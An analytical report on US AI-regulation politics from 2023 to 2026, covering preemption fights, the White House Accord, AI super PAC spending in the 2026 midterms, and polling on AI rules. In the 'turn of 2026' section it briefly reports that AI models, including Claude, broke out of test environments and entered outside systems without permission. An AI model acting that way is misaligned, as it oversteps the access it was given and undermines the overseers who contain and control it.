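| Children's safety | Texas's law on child pornography | Said it was safe | Exempted from the proposed federal law | Keep general laws that protect children |
| Deepfakes and likeness | Tennessee's ELVIS Act, on imitating artists' voices | Said it was exempt | Listed no specific exemption | Keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection |

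The effort to block state laws targeted both frontier safety rules and Colorado's law, which Cruz brought up again after the moratorium was defeated. Because the moratorium also covered "automated decision systems," it would have blocked state rules on software for hiring or setting rents, which have nothing to do with extinction risk.

The moratorium's supporters outside Congress showed even less sign of reacting to warnings. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a press release from Cruz's side, quotes eleven of them. They mostly want to beat China and to spare companies, especially start-ups, a patchwork of state rules. None mentions catastrophic risk, and only one, the Club for Growth, names particular states. The eleven include associations of retailers and manufacturers. Few of their members would train a frontier model, but many might use software covered by a law like Colorado's.

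A draft of the executive order that leaked in November 2025, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, provides better evidence. It described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk, and blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had used almost the same words against Anthropic five weeks earlier, and the draft gave him a leading role in carrying out the policy. No public record shows who wrote the passage, but at least some officials evidently resented the warnings and were ready to say so in a presidential order.

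The version Trump signed three weeks later contained neither passage. Officials may have thought Colorado's law was an easier target, or that an attack on safety advocates wouldn't help in court. The order still threatened SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and asked for a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that could override the states' rules.

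The draft executive order is some of the best federal evidence for claim 3, that alarming language caused extra opposition. But House Republicans had proposed the moratorium in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53. The draft also blamed the same "fear-based" strategy for Colorado's law, which concerned discrimination. Its plan to challenge state laws for interfering with interstate commerce closely resembled an argument that Andreessen Horowitz had published in September, according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Companies wanted preemption for their own reasons and would probably have sought it even without a frontier-safety bill.

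### The turn of 2026

Less than two months after publishing its framework, the White House was considering stricter oversight than any state had enacted. Previews of Anthropic's model Mythos in the spring had shown how quickly AI could find and exploit weaknesses in software. By early May, officials were discussing a rule that would require some frontier models to get government clearance before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

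The change alarmed opponents of regulation. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance, it doesn’t have a policy* (2026), Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote that new models seemed to have "spooked" the administration. He called the change an overcorrection and preferred companies' existing voluntary testing agreements with the government. In June Trump chose a voluntary system, under which the government would examine frontier models before release.

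Then models began breaking into real systems. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to:

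- monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure models don't hack into systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

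Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* pointed out that the clause about hacking closely follows the summer's incidents. The six companies promised a Republican president the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required, two years after Newsom vetoed the bill.

But the accord was only a promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord has no penalties, no common auditor and no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) compared the accord with the voluntary commitments Biden obtained from companies in 2023, and described it as a light-touch choice at a time of growing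 calls for regulation. The companies may have signed partly to make legislation less likely, though the text says its measures might become law "over time".

On 3 December the administration announced that the companies would form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They would adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

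### Did Washington stop listening?

At the end of 2024, Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that the incoming administration seemed "less inclined to listen to AI doomsaying". Her forecast held for a little over a year. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and backed preempting state AI laws, and his officials drafted a criticism of laws based on fear of catastrophe. She also correctly predicted an intense fight over state laws.

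By May 2026 the forecast no longer held. Senior officials were seriously discussing government clearance for new models, which resembles the licensing that Weiss-Blatt had listed among the extreme ideas of 2024. They didn't adopt it, but they asked companies for audits and controls against some of the dangers that safety advocates had described.

The advocates had not necessarily persuaded the officials. The officials' stated concern was hacking, which they could observe, and a person can want protection from hacking without believing that AI may end humanity. Trump also had reasons to look responsive to the public five weeks before the midterms. Still, if the warnings of 2023 and 2024 had permanently discredited the cause, officials should have found it harder to take up outside audits and monitoring for alignment, which they associated with people they had recently accused of fear-mongering.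 Congress was moving the same way. In November 2026, House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and more than two dozen representatives had joined by the end of the month.

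## What the 2026 elections show about the cost of supporting AI rules

In 2026, several politicians who had written state AI laws ran for Congress, and two rival networks of super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms. If voters disliked safety rules, or if the industry could punish the people who wrote them, these candidates should have done worse in their races.

### The two networks

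The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. It wants light regulation under a national framework that overrides state laws. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), its largest donors by March 2026 were Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Most of the money goes to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

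The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge sum, spending it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and funding friendly candidates in both parties. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, had advised Fairshake, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026).

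Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First supports transparency rules for frontier AI companies and opposes federal preemption of state laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to the group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, though a gift for other purposes can free up money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network's lead super PAC. The midterms were therefore partly a contest between two groups of AI companies and investors. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised it for passing at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs while asking AI companies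 to be more open.

Both networks announced larger sums than the federal filings show. Leading the Future's network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the main committee's report to the Federal Election Commission (Leading the Future, 2026) shows $50.3 million. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) reports that the committee had paid out about $52 million by mid-October 2026, including $47 million to other committees. Adding those transfers to what the other committees spent would count the same money twice.

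The safest measure is what each committee spent directly for or against candidates. By 1 December, Think Big had spent $18.8 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Citation Needed, a tracker run by the researcher Molly White, lists $16.3 million for American Mission and $2.5 million for Building the Future, which joined the network later. Together they spent about $38 million in federal races. NDTV Profit gives higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, the latter by that group's own count. These totals may include state races and issue advertising.

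### Alex Bores's defeat in New York

In October 2025, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly succeed him. Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

Its first television advertisement against him, in December 2025, attacked his record on AI. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the ad said he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", crush innovation and eliminate jobs in New York without keeping people safe. Opponents could have said the same about almost any technology law, whatever its sponsor believed about extinction.

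The advertisement also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, were backing Bores. Popular Information called this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had funded effective altruist groups before his arrest. This attack did depend on the safety movement's donors, though not on its warnings. Leicht had predicted that opponents would use those donors against the movement.

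Early signs suggested that the campaign was helping Bores. He presented himself as the candidate whom a handful of AI billionaires wanted to stop. Just before the vote, WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* reported that the advertisements, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. Many of these messages supported him. Public First's network spent heavily on his behalf, and a separate super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million more.

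Leading the Future's network spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores and Public First's network spent $13.2 million supporting him, according to HR NEWS (2026), which based its totals on federal filings. Reports after the midterms put Public First's spending on him at about $15 million.

Bores, Leading the Future's main target, lost to his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%. The result is weak evidence that voters punished Bores for the RAISE Act, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Lasher also had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. The attacks on Bores may have lost him the four points he needed, or lifted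 him from the middle of the field to second place.

The victory also caused trouble for its funders. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the Bores campaign. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

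### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Two other sponsors of state AI laws won House seats with Public First's support. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won in San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, won Colorado's 8th district.

Wiener had sponsored the bill that critics most often cite as panic-driven legislation, and it didn't keep him out of Congress two years later. But San Francisco reliably elects Democrats, so he didn't have to win over a sceptical district. Rutinel did, because a Republican had narrowly won the 8th district in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Rutinel also made his work on AI law central to his campaign. His law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, however, so his victory is weak evidence of how voters regard rules against catastrophe.

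Think Big's filings list $8.16 million in spending against Bores and none against Wiener or Rutinel. Wiener's and Rutinel's results suggest that writing an AI law doesn't by itself lead voters to punish a legislator. They don't show whether such a legislator can survive an expensive attack, and Bores's race is the only real test of that.

### Why the success rates mislead

Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress, and ten (59%) won. Leading the Future backed 48, and 41 (85%) won. NDTV Profit published these figures when two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still uncalled. If Leading the Future's candidates won both, its total would rise to 43 of 48 (90%).

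The networks entered different kinds of races, so these rates don't show that voters preferred candidates who favoured light regulation. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31% of it in competitive races. Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election by then. It had put nearly all its money into primaries, where many of the outcomes were in doubt. A group can achieve a high success rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway, and it may still benefit, because the winners might be more willing to talk to it.

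When Leading the Future did take risks, it usually lost. Its largest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The network also spent more than $500,000 each, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, Republicans who both lost to Democrats.

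2026 was a terrible year for almost any Republican in a close race, though supporters of regulation treated these defeats as a rejection of the industry. Democrats won 260 House seats and gained nine in the Senate, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026). PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general-election spending went to the winning side. The share was 3% of $345 million for SLF PAC, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races, and all of $281.5 million for WinSenate, its Democratic counterpart. Both groups exist to elect their party's candidates and had no particular position on AI. A group that supported Republicans in competitive seats would therefore have looked unpopular even if data centres had not been an issue.

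Many voters also had no way of knowing that AI policy was involved. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". A vote for McAdams after seeing such an advertisement therefore doesn't show support for federal preemption. Public First's super PACs similarly praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

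Some winners didn't share their sponsors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First also ran advertisements for him, citing his apparent opposition to preemption. McAdams called for "federal guardrails" after his victory. If both sides can claim the same winner, the number of winners is a poor measure of support for either side.

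### What voters told the pollsters

Surveys give more direct evidence about AI than the election results do, but their questions were mostly about data centres. The table combines two exit polls with an August 2026 national survey of 1,000 adults.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI's effect on society | Two-thirds expected more harm than help |
| NBC exit poll | Data centres' importance to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |
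| NBC exit poll | A new data centre in the voter's community | 76% opposed |
| CBS exit poll | Data centres' importance to the vote | A major factor for over half, but not the most crucial issue |
| August survey | A new data centre in the respondent's community | 65% opposed |

The second row is easy to overinterpret. Daily Caller News Foundation reported that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or major, but *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) says the question was about data centres. It also reports that voters worried more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

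People oppose data centres for many reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes answers from the August survey, in which people explained the opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, the view closest to that of the safety advocates. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale.

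The two subjects are partly connected, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that voters in the CBS poll who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that data centres stood for people's fear of being replaced and losing their jobs. He may be right, but jobs are not among the reasons the August researchers list. The exit-poll results that NBC and CBS reported also don't separate unemployment from other harms, so a voter who expects AI to do more harm than good may be thinking of a lost job, a child's chatbot or the end of humanity. Those results contain nothing about extinction or rules for frontier models.

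Opposition to data centres probably helped Democrats somewhat. In the August survey, people who opposed them were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, and some voters may have turned against data centres because Democrats they already liked were campaigning against them.

### Penalties that election results might miss

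Supporting AI rules did not visibly hurt candidates in 2026. Three well-known politicians who had written state AI laws ran for Congress. Two won, and the third lost to a rival who also campaigned on AI safety. Talking about extinction didn't seem to hurt candidates either. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia won easily, and in his victory speech he attacked technology executives for building bunkers while they warn that their own AI could wipe out humanity.

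Supporting AI rules might still carry a political penalty that election results don't show. White, the researcher behind Citation Needed, told NPR before the primary that one junior member of Congress would hardly change AI policy, and that the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. A state legislator who saw Bores need $13 million of outside help might decide to sponsor a housing bill instead of an AI bill, and no filing would record that decision. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, instead expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than they fear the industry's money. Donalds's change of position fits that view, but the new Congress hasn't voted on anything yet.

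Leading the Future also doesn't need to persuade the public in order to block AI regulation. Its spokesman pointed out after the midterms that such regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Blocking a bill therefore takes fewer allies than passing one, and the network, which helped elect 41 members, may have enough.

### Was the spending itself a backlash?

Leading the Future's spending is plainly countermobilisation. Whether it was also backlash depends on the baseline, and Fairshake is a rough one. The cryptocurrency industry had built the same kind of political operation, with one of the same strategists, to fight rules that had nothing to do with extinction. It spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, several times what Leading the Future's committees spent on federal candidates. Investors who had seen that method work in 2024 had good reason to try it when states began to regulate AI.

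The network's choice of Bores as its first target is better evidence for those who blame the advocates. By Citation Needed's July count, the network had opposed no one else on any significant scale, and Bores had written a frontier-safety law, the RAISE Act. That suggests safety rules bothered its donors more than most AI rules did. But the version the legislature passed also exposed developers to heavy costs, and the advertisement attacked the law as bad for business. The spending gives some support to claim 2, that opposition grew beyond the usual level, but very little to claim 3, that alarming language was the reason.

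The clearer backlash in these elections was against the industry's campaign. Carson and Stewart founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, and its organisers credited anger at the attacks on candidates who favoured regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Fundraisers often make such claims, and Anthropic would probably have spent money on politics anyway. But in June two Democratic operatives started Guardrails Alliance, another super PAC opposing Leading the Future. It says its donors include current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

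## Whether warnings turned the public against AI rules

If warnings about AI had turned voters against regulation, surveys should show it in one of two ways. Support for rules might have fallen after prominent warnings or bills and stayed down, which would meet the definition of opinion backlash that Bishin, Hayes and colleagues used in their work on gay rights. Or the gap between the parties might have widened as Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Total support could then remain unchanged, if it rose among Democrats while falling among Republicans.

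Both tests need polls that ask the same question in the same words for several years, and Our World in Data notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. Most of the longer series measure worry about AI, which people can feel without wanting any particular law.

### Surveys that repeat the same question

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It then barely changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

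Both open letters about AI appeared during the jump, but GPT-4 also came out then, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. The series can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products. People did grow more worried in those months, as the signatories presumably wanted, and the fight over SB 1047 a year later had no visible effect on the national total.

Overall concern stayed steady, but it changed considerably within age groups. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Both groups lived through the same warnings, so anyone who attributes the older group's decline to a reaction against alarm would also have to explain why concern rose among the young. Jobs may be part of the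 reason for that rise, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment grew from 61% to 73% in two years.

Results from Gallup's surveys with Bentley University changed more. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026). The fall fits the tech panic cycle, in which people get used to a technology and stop fearing it, but the rebound does not.

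Few pollsters have repeated a question about the rules themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, and the share of adults who said it wasn't rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. California and New York passed their first frontier-model laws between the two surveys, so a backlash against new rules might have shown up in the second, though the comparison covers only one year.

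Support for regulation appears to fall between two other Pew surveys, but their questions differed and the later survey had many more undecided people. In 2023, 67% of respondents feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI (Governing, 2023). In 2024, 58% feared this about AI in general, and 21% feared that the government would go too far (Bevan, 2026, *To AI or Not To AI?*). Among those who chose a side in 2024, 73% thought regulation would be too weak, so opinion hadn't turned against rules.

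### Republicans and Democrats

Pew has asked supporters of each party three questions in the same words at different times. The figures on concern come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and those on confidence come from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

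| Question | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 |
| | 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 16 |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 1 |
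| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 |

The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' concern about AI almost disappeared, because Republicans became less worried and Democrats became more worried. After Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, Republicans became more confident in the government than Democrats, probably because people trust a government run by their own party.

The partisan gap in trust in AI companies did widen. Republicans came to trust the companies more, and Democrats less, over two years in which many technology executives moved closer to Trump. Warnings about extinction aren't needed to explain either change. But the gap could lead to partisan disagreement about AI rules, because people who trust a company have less reason to want the government to check its work.

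When pollsters have asked about rules directly, majorities of both parties have usually wanted them. The size of the gap depends on the question:

- In Pew's 2024 survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much, as McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, reported.
- In a 2025 survey by Gallup, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.
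- In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The gap widened to 24 points in the last survey, after two surveys with gaps of nine, but this may overstate polarisation over AI rules. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far, and a Republican who wants strict rules may still be reluctant to say that Trump has done too little. Navigator Research asked whether there should be more regulation to limit AI's harm to society and found a gap of only four points.

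There is one weak sign that Republicans have cooled on strict AI rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that majorities of both parties in a March 2025 poll preferred stricter rules even if they made the United States somewhat less competitive. When the same pollster asked about losing the lead to China in April 2026, Swartz reports only that more Republicans favoured strict rules than opposed them. Naming China might account for the difference.

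### Why demand for rules can fall without a backlash

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is cold and stops when it is warm enough. In his model, demand for more of a policy is the difference between what people want and what they think they already have:

*R = P\* − P*

*P\** is the amount of regulation the public wants, *P* is the amount it sees, and *R* is the demand for more. Suppose people want seven units of AI regulation and see three, so their demand for more is four. If a new law adds two units, the demand falls to two, even though people still want seven. In a backlash, *P\** itself would fall, for example from seven to five.

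A pollster who asks whether the government is doing enough measures *R* and can't tell these two cases apart. Gallup's question about maintaining safety rules even if AI develops more slowly comes closer to measuring *P\**, because the answer depends less on what the government has done recently.

Under the model, demand for more rules should fall after a law like SB 53 passes and rise when politicians remove rules or try to block them. The increase in Quinnipiac's figure fits the model if people noticed Washington's attempts to override state laws more than they noticed the laws themselves. But that assumes people follow policy closely, and probably few Americans could describe SB 53.

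A simpler explanation is that *P\** rose because AI was becoming more powerful and more common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of adults who use chatbots grew from a third to about half between 2024 and 2026, and that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Some evidence suggests that people take existing rules into account. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Their support for legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether they considered the EU's rules adequate. The interviews took place only once, so they can't show whether demand for regulation falls as rules arrive.

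If Congress passes a substantial AI law in 2027, the share of Americans who say the government does too little will probably drop. That could happen because the law satisfied people, though its opponents may call it a backlash.

### A choice between safety and innovation

Nearly everyone can support "safety rules" in a survey question because it mentions no drawbacks. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people choose. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

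They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals whose features vary at random. The proposals differed in their goal (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether the rules would be national or international. Each person compared nine pairs, three each about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Randomizing the features let the researchers estimate how much each one mattered.

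People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its goal was safety. They also slightly preferred governments over firms and international over national rules, but these two features mattered about a quarter as much.

The 12-point effect understates how often people chose safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same goal, so the goal couldn't affect the choice. If the whole effect came from the other 57%, people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time when they had to pick between them. That is a clear majority, but far below the 80% who back safety rules in some surveys.

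The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and wasn't statistically significant in China. About four in ten people failed a demanding test of careful reading, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

Across the seven countries combined, left–right ideology made no difference to which proposals people preferred, so there was no general right-wing reaction against safety. People who saw AI as riskier favoured safety more strongly, which suggests that warnings increase support for safety rules if they make people see more risk. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to hear a warning, and people who already prefer caution may see more risk in everything.

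The experiment is also limited evidence about frontier-model laws. Respondents could have read "people's safety against AI harms" as protection from a biased police camera, and those who preferred innovation were still choosing a form of regulation. A single survey also can't show whether support had changed since 2023.

### How wording changed the polls on SB 1047

In August 2024, a California Chamber of Commerce poll suggested that Californians opposed SB 1047. A month later, they seemed to support it by 62% to 25%. Opinion probably hadn't changed that quickly, because another poll in early August had found 65% in favour and 25% against, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*.

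*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) shows that, before asking about the bill, the Chamber's pollster told 1,005 likely voters that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The poll also warned about fines for start-ups, and its question on the bill mentioned "orders from state bureaucrats" and companies leaving the state. The question gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention any danger from AI. The Chamber's representative told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Senator Wiener said it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

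Supporters had also asked a one-sided question. In May the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The 800 likely voters read that companies would test their most powerful systems for risks such as biological weapons and attacks on the power grid. They read nothing about costs or objections, and 77% supported the proposal.

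AIPI's July poll, *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), included arguments from both sides and found 59% support for the bill. Critics still objected to AIPI's wording, so its director, Daniel Colson, wrote new questions with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results from 1,018 likely voters, surveyed in mid-September after the legislature had passed the bill.

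| Poll in 2024 | What people read about the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Tests and safeguards against catastrophe; no objections | 77% | Not stated |
| July, AIPI | Arguments from both sides, including "fear mongering" | 59% | 20% |
| August, promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | Fines, bureaucrats and companies leaving; no arguments in favour | 28% | 46% |
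| September, AIPI with Ball | Arguments from both sides, which an opponent helped to write | 62% | 25% |

The September poll is the best of the four because people who disagreed about the bill had agreed on the question. The question mentioned a new state board, audits and lawsuits by the attorney general, then described the possible harm to open-source AI before giving the case for the bill. Even so, 53% of Republicans supported the bill.

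The same people were more evenly split on later questions. Supporters of the bill led by 37 points on the first question. When Colson and Ball presented further arguments and asked which side people agreed with more, the lead fell to 26 points. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, it fell to 15. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, both Democrats, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. Democrats and Republicans sided with the supporters at similar rates, 50% and 47%. Hearing more of the debate might therefore have made voters less enthusiastic about SB 1047, though it most likely wouldn't have turned them against it.

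Wording also affected whether people wanted California to act. The Chamber's pollster asked whether federal or state government was better placed to set AI policy, and people chose the federal government by 51% to 25%. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only federal rules. Many Californians apparently preferred a national law but wanted a state law if Congress didn't pass one.

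The July poll comes closest to testing the "AI panic" charge on voters. AIPI told people that opponents accused the bill's supporters of "fear mongering", while the supporters' case mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. When AIPI later repeated both cases and asked which one people agreed with more, 57% chose the supporters' and 16% the opponents'. The opponents' case also included other objections, and AIPI didn't give a comparison group a version without the fear-mongering charge, so the charge's separate effect is unknown. But it clearly didn't persuade many people to oppose the bill.

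### Supporting a bill and caring about it

A person who reads a paragraph about a bill and says "support" may never have heard of it before and may never think of it again. AIPI's July poll shows how support shrinks as the questions come closer to real political decisions:

- 59% supported the bill as described.
- 52% wanted Newsom to sign it.
- 47% wanted their representatives in the legislature to vote for it.
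- 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a representative who supported it.

Opposition didn't grow to match. Only 15% wanted their representatives to vote against the bill, while 38% were undecided, up from 22% on the first question. On the last question, 16% said they would be less likely to vote for a representative who supported the bill, and 47% said it would make no difference.

Pollsters can make AI look important by asking about it alone. In the May poll, 61% of likely voters called AI safety rules a "very important" priority for California. In a Fox News survey of May 2026, 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026). But people didn't have to rank AI against housing or prices in answering either question. When Navigator Research had people choose their top issues, few picked AI, although 60% wanted more regulation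 of it. Many voters in the 2026 exit polls called data centres a major factor, which suggests that at least one AI issue has since become more important to them.

### Experiments with frightening messages

Surveys can show that opinion held steady while the warnings continued, but not how it would have changed without them. Researchers can test the effect of a warning on a small scale by randomly choosing who sees one.

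In the University of Zurich study of apocalyptic warnings, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

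That result counters the worry about crowding out, but it is weaker evidence about backlash. A reader who becomes more worried may still dislike a particular bill. An online experiment also measures the response to a few headlines within minutes, whereas the campaign of 2023 and 2024 lasted many months and opponents constantly responded to it.

The study that Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Andrew Ng both cited in spring 2026 seems to conflict with this one, because they took it to show that doomsday warnings neither concern nor mobilise the public. The two results are easier to reconcile if warnings make people somewhat more worried about a catastrophe but leave it low among the things they would act on. People weren't turning against the advocates in either case.

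Researchers could test claim 3, that alarming language caused the extra opposition, by giving everyone the same bill and varying only the reason for it. Some people would read about extinction, others about cyberattacks, and others just the provisions. Researchers would then measure support for the bill, preferably again some weeks later and after a reply from its opponents. The SB 1047 polls come close to this, but they changed the bill's description and the arguments at the same time.

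### What other movements suggest

Calls for a pause and protests outside AI laboratories also raise the question of whether the most extreme advocates damage the moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and the researchers varied whether a second group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property.

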